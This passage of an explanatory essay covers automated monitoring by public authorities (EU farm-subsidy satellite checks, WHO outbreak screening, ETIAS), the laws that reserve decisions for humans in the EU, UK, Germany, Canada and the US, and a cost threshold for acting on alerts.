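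The software assigned no red lights on its own at that stage. It gave a yellow light even to a meadow that had visibly become a building site in April, although Sinergise planned to make such parcels red automatically. The software could therefore confirm a farmer's claim by itself but not reject one.

A yellow light calls for closer examination, and often the cheapest option is to wait for the next satellite pass. An expert can also check the image series, the vegetation curve or more detailed aerial photographs, which may show things that a single measurement misses. On one Slovenian meadow, the farmer mowed a strip at a time over two weeks. The average for a whole parcel can blur such gradual work, so the system also looked for mowing pixel by pixel. On another meadow, neither the markers nor the images showed any mowing, but it could still have taken place, and only a visit to the site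 could establish whether it had.

### Notice, photographs and payment

Ireland's 2026 season shows how the farmer enters the process. The agriculture department first ran checks that needed no satellite data, looking for overlapping parcels, double claims and claims for too much land. The Irish Farmers Journal's *Important opportunity to correct your BISS applications* (2026) reports that the department found errors in about 4,600 applications and that farmers could correct them without penalty until 22 June. Satellite notices were to follow from 24 June, and the Irish politician Sean Canney (2026) told farmers that only a minority of them would receive one. The first round concerned possible artificial surfaces, such as buildings.

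A farmer who receives a satellite notice also gets a request for geotagged photographs, which record where they were taken. She takes them with a phone app called Agrisnap. The notice may concern an ineligible crop, a roadway or house on the claimed land, or a crop other than the declared one, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Eye in the sky monitoring farming activity*. An inspector may visit if the department needs more clarity. The payment can go ahead if the photographs settle the matter in the farmer's favour. Otherwise, she can amend the claim, or the agency can refuse payment for that land.

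Failure to reply may delay the payment. A yellow light can therefore lead to an adverse action against a farmer who is ill or has missed the message, without anyone establishing that the claim was wrong. An agency could reduce that risk by recording which farmers have opened the notice and telephoning those who haven't.

Photographs cost the agency less than a visit, but they move part of the work to the farmer. EuroGeographics found that farmers more or less accepted requests for photographs, provided they were not too frequent. This limits how many yellow lights an agency can produce. The photographs also need checking, and the slides recommend automating this too. If one program raises the alert and another judges the photograph, the agency will need to know whether both make the same mistakes.

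Farmers can usually amend or withdraw a claim until a deadline. According to a recital in the EU's implementing rules (available on EUR-Lex), this is because an authority that checks all claims for a payment does not need penalties as a deterrent. When inspectors visited only one farmer in twenty, penalties also had to discourage the other nineteen from making invalid claims.

One objection to this leniency is that a farmer could now claim too much and withdraw the excess only if a warning arrives. If the monitoring misses the overclaim, she keeps the money, so the argument for leniency depends on how reliable the monitoring is. The rules do restrict amendments. For example, a farmer cannot use one to escape a breach that the satellites could not monitor and that came to light in another way. She also cannot amend the claim after the agency has told her of a planned visit.

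The idea of warning people first predates the 2023 system. *Control system and administrative penalties in relation to cross compliance*, an earlier set of rules on the standards attached to farm payments, required authorities that monitored by satellite to share provisional results and warnings with farmers, who could then correct any problems before the authority reached its conclusions.

### What satellites cannot see

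Agencies cannot check some conditions from satellite images. For example, the EU pays a supplement to young farmers, but an image does not show a farmer's age or whether a green field was treated with organic or synthetic fertiliser. An agency has to check such conditions through visits, documents or other records.

Other conditions are visible in principle but not with the available images. Cloud hides the land from Sentinel-2 for long periods, particularly in northern and mountainous regions. Very small parcels are also difficult to monitor. Some countries set the minimum size at one pixel, or 100 square metres, whereas one project used three pixels and a Joint Research Centre study used eight. A pixel on the edge of a narrow field mixes light from both sides of the boundary, so a low minimum gives wider coverage but less reliable results. Commercial satellites produce sharper images, but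 the agency has to pay for them and may not be free to show them to the farmer.

The software also needs examples to learn from, and most of these come from farmers' declarations. This works well for common crops, because few declarations are wrong and the software can tolerate some errors. There are too few examples of rare crops and none of forbidden practices, because farmers do not declare them. The system is therefore likely to be weakest on some of the breaches that an authority most wants to find.

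A good design marks a field yellow, rather than green or red, when evidence is lacking, for example because the field was under cloud all summer. An agency should send conditions that satellites cannot monitor, such as the farmer's age, to a different check from the start. The European Commission would like member states to write more conditions that satellites can monitor, so that more farmers benefit from early warnings. That would make checks cheaper, but it could also lead policymakers to favour rules that are easy to monitor. A rule that a field must be green in winter is easier to monitor than a rule about fertiliser, regardless of which does more for the soil.

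### Corrections and errors

In the 2023 claim year, the monitoring led farmers to correct their applications for 3.3 million hectares, about 2% of the EU's farmland. The European Commission presents this as a benefit to administrations and to farmers, who avoided penalties. The figure shows that the warnings had a large effect, but it provides little evidence of their precision because it measures hectares corrected, not alerts. It could also include valid parcels that farmers withdrew in response to false alerts, since withdrawing a parcel can be less trouble than photographing it.

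Measuring the errors has been difficult. In 2023 EuroGeographics reported that agencies lacked reference data, meaning parcels whose true use was known from an independent source. Without such data, they could not measure a method's reliability or compare two methods. Agencies also disclosed very little about the thresholds that determine the colours, probably because choosing them seemed difficult and somewhat arbitrary.

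The EU has since revised the annual quality test. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2026, requires each member state to check a representative sample of parcels using images good enough to be conclusive or, where necessary, a visit. Because the sample represents all parcels, it should include green ones and so reveal misses, which the French camera users mostly failed to look for. The state must express wrong decisions in hectares.

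It must also count the parcels where monitoring found a breach and the parcels that still failed the conditions after the amendment deadline. Suppose the first number is 10,000 and the second is 1,500. The difference suggests that warnings led to many corrections, though some of the 10,000 may have been false alerts and some of the 1,500 may never have triggered an alert. The regulation therefore requires a record of whether each amendment followed a satellite warning, the farmer's own action or something else.

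The results must lead to changes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/148* (2026) requires a member state to report its remedies for any deficiencies. If a serious deficiency recurs in a second consecutive year without improvement, the Commission must request an action plan. A faulty marker should therefore not stay in use for many seasons, although a farmer may still encounter it twice.

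The new test covers only conditions that satellites or equivalent data can monitor. According to the European Commission's explanatory memorandum, the main practical effect will be fewer farm visits, and information on other conditions will come from the member states' own controls. A good result will not mean that all payments were correct, since a country could do well on mowing while paying the young-farmer supplement to the wrong people.

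### Outbreak reports at the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) screens news articles, official notices and other reports for signs of outbreaks, using a similar sequence to the farm agencies but with much less time. Software collects and sorts the reports, and analysts pick out the signals. In the next stage, triage, they discard duplicates, old news and irrelevant items, such as an article about football fever. Verification establishes whether the event is real. Risk assessment then covers how severe it is, how far it may spread and whether the country can contain it.

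The World Economic Forum reported in January 2019 that in each month of 2018, WHO tracked about 7,000 new signals, which led to 300 follow-ups, 30 investigations and 10 full risk assessments.

| Monthly figure, 2018 | Number | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| New signals | 7,000 | |
| Follow-ups | 300 | 4.3% |
| Investigations | 30 | 10% |
| Full risk assessments | 10 | 33% |

Only about one signal in 700 led to a full assessment, and the first selection removed more than 95% of signals. The categories do not correspond exactly to the four stages, and the figures predate the Covid-19 pandemic. They also do not measure how many of the 6,700 signals without a follow-up were real outbreaks. If even one in a thousand of those dismissals were wrong, about seven events would be missed each month.

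The party concerned here is a government, which WHO contacts at the verification stage. Article 9 of the International Health Regulations requires WHO to consult the country and seek verification before acting on an unofficial report. Under Article 10, the country has 24 hours to send at least a first reply or an acknowledgement. A government may deny an outbreak for reasons such as protecting its tourist trade, so a denial is weaker evidence than a laboratory result. If the country refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

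An outbreak can grow while analysts wait for better evidence, whereas an ineligible field can still be checked next month. Analysts tracking outbreaks therefore have reason to keep doubtful signals under review for longer and to begin assessing the risk before verification is complete. A false alert at this stage takes up some staff time and means sending an awkward message to a health ministry. It does far more harm if other countries respond by closing their borders.

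### ETIAS: three stages and a clock

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is designed to screen people who can visit Europe without a visa, but it is not yet operating. In February, the official *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026) listed a 2027 launch among common media mistakes and gave the last quarter of 2026 as the start date. In August the launch was delayed again, with no new date, as Euronews reported in *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026).

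Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has since announced a launch in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!* (2026), but the Commission will set the date only when all the conditions are met. Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* reports that the EU was still not accepting applications in November 2026. There are therefore no results to report, only the legal design in Regulation (EU) 2018/1240.

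The traveller has asked for a decision, unlike most people under automated monitoring. The first stage automatically compares her application with EU databases, including those for visas, border crossings, police alerts and the criminal records of non-EU nationals. It also checks the application against a watchlist and a set of risk rules. If there is no hit, the system issues the authorisation, usually within minutes.

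A hit goes to the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency. The unit has 12 hours from receiving the application file to check whether the data concern the applicant, but it does not judge whether the traveller is dangerous. The check is useful when a common name or a mistyped passport number has caused a false match. If the hit belongs to somebody else, staff delete it and the system issues the authorisation.

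If the hit matches, or doubt remains, the file goes to the national unit of the responsible country. Officials there assess the application and grant or refuse it. The whole process must normally finish within 96 hours of the application. If the national unit asks for further documents, the traveller has ten days to send them and the unit then has another 96 hours to decide. An interview can extend the process by up to 30 days.

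The regulation also sets a deadline for authorities. The national unit may have to consult another country, which has 60 hours to reply, and a failure to reply counts as a favourable opinion. This prevents the traveller from losing her trip because an office failed to answer, but a warning sent after the deadline may come too late. In the Irish farm system, by contrast, it is the farmer who faces the consequences if she doesn't respond. A traveller with an authorisation can still be turned away at the border, where guards check her documents and the other entry conditions.

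Each of the three stages checks something different, which is good design, but they may all depend on the same record. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska włączy się do unijnego systemu informacji o podróży ETIAS*, the watchlist will include people suspected of terrorism or other serious crimes, and people whom authorities have grounds to believe will commit them. The Central Unit can confirm that the traveller is the person on the list, but not that she belongs there. If the national unit reads only the same entry, a mistake by the authority that made it will pass through all three stages, so the officials need access to the evidence behind the entry.

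## What the law reserves for a human decision

Under the ETIAS regulation, officials must look at every hit before a country can refuse a traveller. Few monitoring systems have such a specific law, so most authorities have to work out from general rules which decisions need a person. These rules apply in different circumstances, and a system that breaks one may comply with another.

The invented welfare office can serve as a test case. It could organise its search for recipients who have moved abroad in any of these ways:

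- automatic suspension, where the software stops the payment as soon as it raises an alert
- signed suspension, where the software prepares a stop order and an official signs it
- an investigation list, where the software passes names to investigators, who decide what to do

### Decisions by software alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most handling of personal data by public bodies outside policing. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

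Automatic suspension clearly falls under the prohibition, because the software alone takes away a legal entitlement. Signed suspension appears to fall outside it, because a person takes part. The investigation list is harder to classify, because being investigated is unpleasant but does not by itself take away anyone's benefit. In the SyRI case, the Hague court found that a risk notification had a significant effect on private life, but it left open whether the notification was an automated decision under Article 22.

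The prohibition has three exceptions. An automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Public authorities will usually need an authorising law, because welfare recipients have no contract with the welfare office and are hardly free to refuse consent. The GDPR's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may permit such decisions.

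A parliament could therefore authorise automatic suspension, but the CJEU set conditions. The authority must use appropriate statistical procedures, keep the risk of error low and prevent discriminatory effects. The authorising law also cannot set aside the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy and collecting no more data than necessary. The person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and challenge the decision. Article 22 lists these three rights only for decisions based on a contract or consent, but the court included them among the safeguards an authorising law must provide.

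Such a law can still let software make the first decision alone, with an official looking at the file only if the recipient objects. The recipient then has to check the decision, as with tax assessments that software sends out automatically.

Article 22 protects only individuals, so a farming company could not rely on it if a system automatically refused it a subsidy. When police and similar authorities handle data to prevent or investigate crime, a separate directive applies instead. That directive contains a comparable prohibition, which a law can likewise lift if it gives people at least a right to human intervention.

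### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA compares a person with people who have similar characteristics to calculate a score, which is the probability that the person will repay a loan. It told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it decided nothing, because its business partners made the decisions about contracts.

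The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that a score with that much influence on the outcome is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided the rules by describing its score as preparation for the bank's decision, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

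The same reasoning could apply to a suspension that an official has signed. If a central data unit scores benefit recipients and the welfare office stops payments to nearly every recipient with a high score, the score might count as the decision despite the official's signature. By contrast, in the earlier calculation the clerks closed 16,145 of 24,400 alerts, about two-thirds, so an alert alone did not determine what happened to a recipient.

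The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too heavy. If 98% of alerts were right, careful officials would agree with about 98% of them, so a high agreement rate can be consistent with proper checking. But only 18.4% of the welfare office's alerts were right before the clerks' comparison, so officials who signed 98% of the stop orders at that point could not have been checking them properly. An authority should therefore compare its officials' agreement rate with the system's measured precision.

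A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the ruling relied on the German court's description of how lenders use scores. Another case would need its own evidence of what officials do with the output. The ruling is also less certain to cover a score that stays within one authority, because the CJEU was concerned about a gap between separate organisations.

A token signature might not exempt the office from Article 22. European data protection authorities explained in 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid the article by inventing human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An official who may only sign would not meet these requirements, with or without the SCHUFA ruling.

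### The EU's unfinished reform

The EU had not adopted any change to Article 22 by mid-November 2026. The European Commission proposed two easily confused "digital omnibus" packages on the same day in November 2025. The package on artificial intelligence is now law, but the one that would amend the GDPR is not.

The Commission's proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when such decisions are allowed, but the same three exceptions would remain. For contracts, an organisation could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The law firm Steptoe, in *The European Commission Published Its Proposed Reform of the EU Data Protection*, expects the package to significantly change the EU's approach to automated decisions. The campaign group Liberties objects to the change and recalls the Dutch welfare scandal.

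The direct effect on monitoring by public authorities would probably be smaller than either reaction suggests. The clearest new permission concerns contracts, which matter more to banks than to welfare offices. An authority that wanted automatic suspension would still need a law that authorises it and provides safeguards. But the new wording might encourage governments to pass more such laws.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once it has its own position, The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports. In June, two parliamentary committees published a joint draft that largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded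 in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). On 17 November, the collection *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

### The United Kingdom's different starting point

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, software may generally take significant decisions alone if the organisation using it provides safeguards. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox describes this as a move away from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

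The organisation must tell people about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. A significant decision that uses such data can be fully automated only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is either authorised by law or necessary for a contract.

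British data protection law would therefore permit automatic suspension without a special authorising law, provided the office used no sensitive data and had the safeguards in place. The office would still need a legal power to stop the payment. The Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to exercise that power for many social security decisions, if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation.

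For signed suspension, the test is whether there is "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision results from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of involvement qualify. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began consulting on guidance in March 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review should be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture.

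Police forces can withhold the safeguards if, for example, applying them would prejudice an investigation. A force that does so must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected does not have to request this, and may not know that there was a decision. The test for human involvement is much weaker for the intelligence services. The rules on entirely automated decisions do not cover a process in which a human merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, and this might be so even if nobody uses that opportunity.

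### A person for every match

European law on air passenger data requires human review before an alert leaves the unit that produced it, much earlier than the final decision covered by the rules above. Airlines send booking details to a passenger information unit in each member state, which compares them with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case from Belgium, the CJEU upheld the directive behind this system but interpreted it narrowly.

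According to the judgment, individual review in 2018 and 2019 showed that the automated matches were wrong for at least five out of six people identified. Precision was therefore at most 17%, slightly below that of the invented welfare detector. The court accepted that the system could still help to fight terrorism and serious crime, because it had already identified passengers who presented a risk. But it held that the system's suitability depended essentially on the human checks working properly.

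Staff must therefore review every match individually by non-automated means before the unit passes it on. The CJEU required member states to give them clear and precise rules, and the unit to set objective criteria for the review. In practice:

- Reviewers must check whether the match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and how far it does so.
- They must also check that the criteria, databases and results are not discriminatory.
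- They may forward a match only if it gives rise to a reasonable suspicion, and not if they have reason to believe the result is discriminatory.
- The unit must document the processing, including the human review, so that others can verify that it was lawful.
- The authorities that receive a match must, where applicable, give preference to the reviewer's result over the software's.

These instructions are more useful than a general duty to keep a person involved. A reviewer can clear a passenger without proving the software wrong, because a match may go further only if there are grounds for reasonable suspicion. A welfare office could adopt a similar rule and forward an alert only when the official can name a fact, apart from the alert, that suggests the recipient has moved.

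The CJEU also ruled out machine-learning systems that change their own criteria or weightings without human intervention or review. If nobody can understand why a program produced a match, individual review could become redundant, and the passenger may be unable to challenge the result. The preset criteria must include circumstances that count for a passenger as well as against her. The unit must review the criteria regularly and use its experience to reduce false matches.

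Under such a rule, even the investigation list would need a human check before names reached an investigator. The office would have to review all 24,400 alerts, which at five minutes each would take about 2,030 hours. Review also intrudes on the people concerned because, according to the judgment, a false match leads to careful analysis of a passenger's data. An official then reads the travel details of someone who should never have attracted attention.

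### Discretion under German law

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) limits the full automation of administrative acts, which are binding rulings in individual cases, such as permits and fee notices. An authority may issue one entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

Discretion means that the law leaves a choice to the authority, often by using the word "may". If a rule sets a fee at 4 euros per square metre, the authority only has to multiply, but if it may also waive the fee in cases of hardship, someone has to decide whether a case deserves a waiver. A margin of assessment, by contrast, arises where the authority has to judge whether a legal condition is met and courts will only partly review its judgment, as with some examination results.

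The rule prevents a machine from exercising a power that the legislature gave to an authority so that the authority could consider individual circumstances. It does not cover every difficult decision. The invented property tax assessment used only a floor area and a rate and involved no discretion, so the rule would not have prevented the factual mistake about the cottage.

Section 24 of the same Act helps with factual mistakes. An authority that issues administrative acts automatically must take account of relevant facts that the person provides and that the automated procedure would not have found. This works only if the person has a chance to provide them before the decision.

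Section 35a also applies only to full automation, so it does not cover a prepared order that an official signs, though signing without thought could be an unlawful failure to exercise discretion. It does not cover investigation lists either, because putting a name on a list is not a binding ruling.

Social security has its own rule, section 31a of the tenth book of the German Social Code, which allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The rule does not mention discretion, but a need to exercise it would be an obvious reason. An alert suggesting that a recipient has moved abroad would arguably be another, so benefits could not be suspended automatically.

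### Rules for the whole risk system

Tax offices have too many returns for officials to examine each one. Section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code (AO) lets them issue assessments automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by entering an explanation in a designated field of the return. Few legal rules let people take their case out of an automated process so easily before the decision.

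Section 88(5) of the code covers the risk management systems that select returns for closer checks. These systems must meet four minimum requirements:

1. Random selection must send enough cases to officials for comprehensive examination.
2. Officials must examine the cases that the system flags.
3. Officials must be able to select other cases for comprehensive examination.
4. The tax authorities must regularly review whether the system achieves its aims.

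Random selection lets officials examine cases the software did not flag, which the other techniques leave unexamined. Suppose software accepts 950,000 returns without a flag, and officials examine 2,000 of these at random. If they find serious errors in 40, or 2%, the office can estimate that the software missed serious errors in about 19,000 returns. Random checks also give people a reason to be honest even if they have worked out how to avoid a flag.

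The section does not specify how many random cases are enough or how often the review must happen. It also forbids publishing details that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation, so outsiders may not be able to check whether the tests are adequate. But checking both flagged and unflagged cases is a good model for other fields.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system and its staffing. *When Is a Decision Automated?* explains that protection under the GDPR depends on whether a decision is solely automated, while protection under the AI Act depends on whether the system is high-risk. The AI Act can therefore cover a system that only advises officials.

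The classification depends mainly on a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. The kinds of monitoring discussed so far are classified roughly as follows.

| Use of AI | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, or reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | High-risk |
| Assessing the security, migration or health risk of people entering a country | High-risk |
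| Profiling people during criminal investigations | High-risk |
| Identifying people remotely by their faces | High-risk, where the Act permits it at all |
| Selecting tax returns for administrative checks | Usually not high-risk |
| Detecting crowds or abandoned objects without identifying anyone | Usually not high-risk |
| Checking fields for farm subsidies | Usually not high-risk, though "public benefits" leaves room for argument |

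The welfare office's detector would probably be high-risk if its output led to suspension. This would be less clear if the detector only produced the investigation list, because the office could argue that the software merely prepares a human assessment. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but never when a system on its list of high-risk uses profiles people. A simple program might fall outside the Act, because software that only executes rules written by people is generally not AI under the Act. Robodebt showed that such programs also need oversight.

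Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Article 26 requires the authority using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system operates, and to suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

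Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require an official to approve each output. An authority could comply by having trained staff supervise automatic suspensions and step in when something looked wrong. It would still need to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, which depends on whether a person took part in the individual decision. The authority has to check both provisions, because trained supervision does not make an unauthorised automated decision lawful.

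The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. The authority may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the system's operator. Each should compare the images before learning the other's answer, because a second person adds little if she only sees that a colleague has confirmed the match.

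EU and national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. This exception is wide, because public authorities are most likely to use such systems in those fields. Article 26 still prevents police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people in recorded footage.

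These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The amending package became law in June 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Some existing systems have longer. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into line, and gave large EU databases such as ETIAS until the end of that year. Until the duties apply, legal requirements for human decisions come mainly from the GDPR, the passenger data rules and national law.

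### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government decides how much human involvement a system needs by estimating the harm it could do. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued in 2019 and since revised, requires departments to complete a questionnaire that places each system on one of four levels. The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them.

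| Level | Expected effects | Can software take the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Yes |
| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | No |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | No |

Under this approach, a parking permit and a deportation do not need the same procedure. But the choice of procedure depends heavily on how a department describes its system. A welfare office might regard suspending benefits as reversible because it can repay the money later, but repayment will not restore a home the recipient has already lost.

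The scoring can also remove the requirement for a human decision. The questionnaire gives an impact score as a percentage of the maximum, and Level III starts above 50%. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions such as consultation and data checks, the method deducts 15% from the impact score. A system at 55% would then fall to Level II, where software could take the final decision. The precautions may be good, but consulting experts before launch does not provide an official who can notice that a particular recipient is in hospital.

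The current guidance for US federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025. Under it, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, among other things, people's rights or safety. AI that produces alerts could therefore qualify even when a person signs the suspension order, because an alert can still be the principal basis for that order.

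For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using systems that did not, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. Unlike the Canadian directive, the memorandum has no level at which a person must always make the final decision.

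A federal agency could therefore follow the memorandum and still let software suspend a payment, but other law may prevent this. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires the state to hold a hearing, with an impartial decision-maker, before it ends welfare payments to people who depend on them. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that the government could stop disability benefits before such a hearing, partly because eligibility did not depend on financial need.

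## Choosing the point where an official takes over

The law often leaves an authority some choice about its hand-over point. Even where the law would allow the invented welfare office to suspend payments automatically, whether the office should do so depends on five questions:

1. Does the decision need judgement?
2. Can the authority undo the harm if the decision is wrong?
3. How much time is there before someone has to act?
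4. Could an official find out something that is missing from the data?
5. How many people would a single error affect?

The office should answer these questions for each action it might take, because the same alert can lead to a telephone call or to the loss of a month's income.

### Working through the questions

If the travel dates are reliable, software can apply a rule that stops a benefit after 90 days abroad. An official must decide the case when the rule allows longer absences for a "good reason" or gives the authority discretion. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act excludes discretionary decisions from full automation.

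The second question matters most for people with little money, because repayment may come too late to undo the harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the office that investigates complaints about Australia's federal government, compares the country's unemployment payment with the poverty line. Most recipients get between 715 and 837 Australian dollars a fortnight, and the poverty line for a single adult is about 978. People on that income are unlikely to have enough savings to last until a mistake is corrected.

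A favourable decision rarely causes this kind of harm, so an authority can often automate approvals and leave refusals to officials. In Slovenia's farm monitoring, for example, software could confirm a claim but not reject one.

When considering time, an authority should distinguish an urgent event from a shortage of staff. If the welfare office pays 100 euros a week and an official needs three days to look at a file, waiting costs at most about 43 euros per correct alert, which the office may be able to recover later. A backlog of 10,000 files makes the wait longer without making any one file an emergency, so it is a reason to hire staff or raise fewer alerts.

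Australia has unusually good figures on what officials learn by talking to people. Under its Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers must attend appointments and apply for jobs, and private employment service providers report those who don't. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the government agency Services Australia investigated 18,170 of the most serious reported failures between April 2022 and July 2024. It overturned 27% of the providers' decisions after talking to the job seeker.

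A medical condition explained 21% of the rejected failures, and another 21% involved people who were confused about what they had to do, such as those who came on the wrong day. A major personal crisis accounted for 10%. Only 7% involved no failure at all, for example because nobody had notified the person properly. Better attendance records would therefore have prevented few of these mistakes, because most of them correctly recorded the absence but not the reason for it.

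Services Australia also assessed whether job seekers could meet their requirements. Of 3,820 people it assessed in three months of 2024, 51% could not. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was information the person had not disclosed before, which an official who only reread the file would have missed.

The fifth question concerns faults that repeat. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule harms the people in her own files, but a program that contains the same mistake applies it to everyone. Where one fault could affect thousands of people, an official should at least examine a random sample before releasing each batch. In the earlier example, missing return journeys caused 15,000 of the welfare office's 24,400 alerts. A sample of 50 would contain about 31 of these alerts, so the official would probably notice the pattern before anyone received a letter.

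Sometimes an office risks harm whether it stops a payment or lets it through. The money may be going to a foreign account from which the office can't recover it, but stopping the payment could leave an honest recipient without food. The office could then let software hold the payment for 24 hours and require an official to decide within that time. If no official decides, the payment should go out.

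### The threshold rule

A simple rule from decision theory helps to compare the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of failing to act. Let A be the cost of a wrongful action, B the cost of a wrongful omission, and p the probability that the alert is correct. Acting causes harm only if the alert is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Doing nothing causes harm only if the alert is right, so its expected cost is p × B. Acting is the better choice when:

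(1 − p) × A < p × B

which gives:

p > A ÷ (A + B)

Suppose a wrongful suspension costs a recipient 600 euros in missed income, charges and trouble, and leaving a wrong payment in place costs the public 400. Suspending the payment then has the lower expected cost only if the probability that the payment is wrong is above 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60%. This threshold changes with the action because different actions have different costs.

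| Action | Cost if wrongful (A) | Cost of not acting (B) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone call | 20 | 400 | 4.8% |
| One month's suspension | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Suspension that leads to eviction | 9,600 | 400 | 96% |

By this measure, the welfare detector's precision of 18.4% is enough to justify a telephone call but not a suspension. The clerk's comparison raises precision to 51.8%, which is still too low for a suspension. A third check raises it to 83.6%, which is enough for an ordinary suspension but not for one that might make someone lose her home. These percentages are averages, so an office that can distinguish strong alerts from weak ones should use the probability for each group.

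The same arithmetic can be used to decide when an official's check is worth its cost. At a probability of 51.8%, doing nothing is cheaper than suspending, with an expected cost of 0.518 × 400, or about 207 euros. A check that always established the truth would remove that cost, so it would be worth up to 207 euros per file. If a two-hour investigation costs 60 euros, it is worth doing whenever the probability is between 15% and 90%. Below 15% the office should close the alert, and above 90% it should suspend without investigating. Officials also make mistakes, which narrows this range.

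At a probability of 90%, ten of every 100 people suspended would have done nothing to lose their benefit. The rule still allows the suspensions because the savings on the other 90 are larger. But a person who is entitled to a benefit, or to a hearing before losing it, does not lose that right because the office saves money on somebody else. The office should therefore rule out actions that would violate a right, and use the threshold only to choose among those that remain. The law may also require stronger proof than the costs suggest, particularly for an accusation of fraud.

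The rule also adds the recipient's loss, A, to the public's loss, B, although 600 euros means more to someone below the poverty line than to a treasury. An office that counts only its own administrative costs might set A at 50, which would lower the threshold for suspension to 11%. An office should publish the values it uses for A and B, or at least explain them to whoever supervises it, so that others can dispute them.

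The formula also does not allow for errors that occur together. Ten wrongful suspensions scattered over a year are easier to correct than 10,000 on one morning, when every telephone line is busy. The formula compares only two options, although an office can usually ask a question, wait for another record or withhold part of a payment.

### Earthquake warnings: no time for an official

Earthquake warning systems use the first, weaker waves of an earthquake to warn people before stronger shaking reaches them. The warning may come only seconds ahead, so an official who stopped to check the readings would use up the time people have to react.

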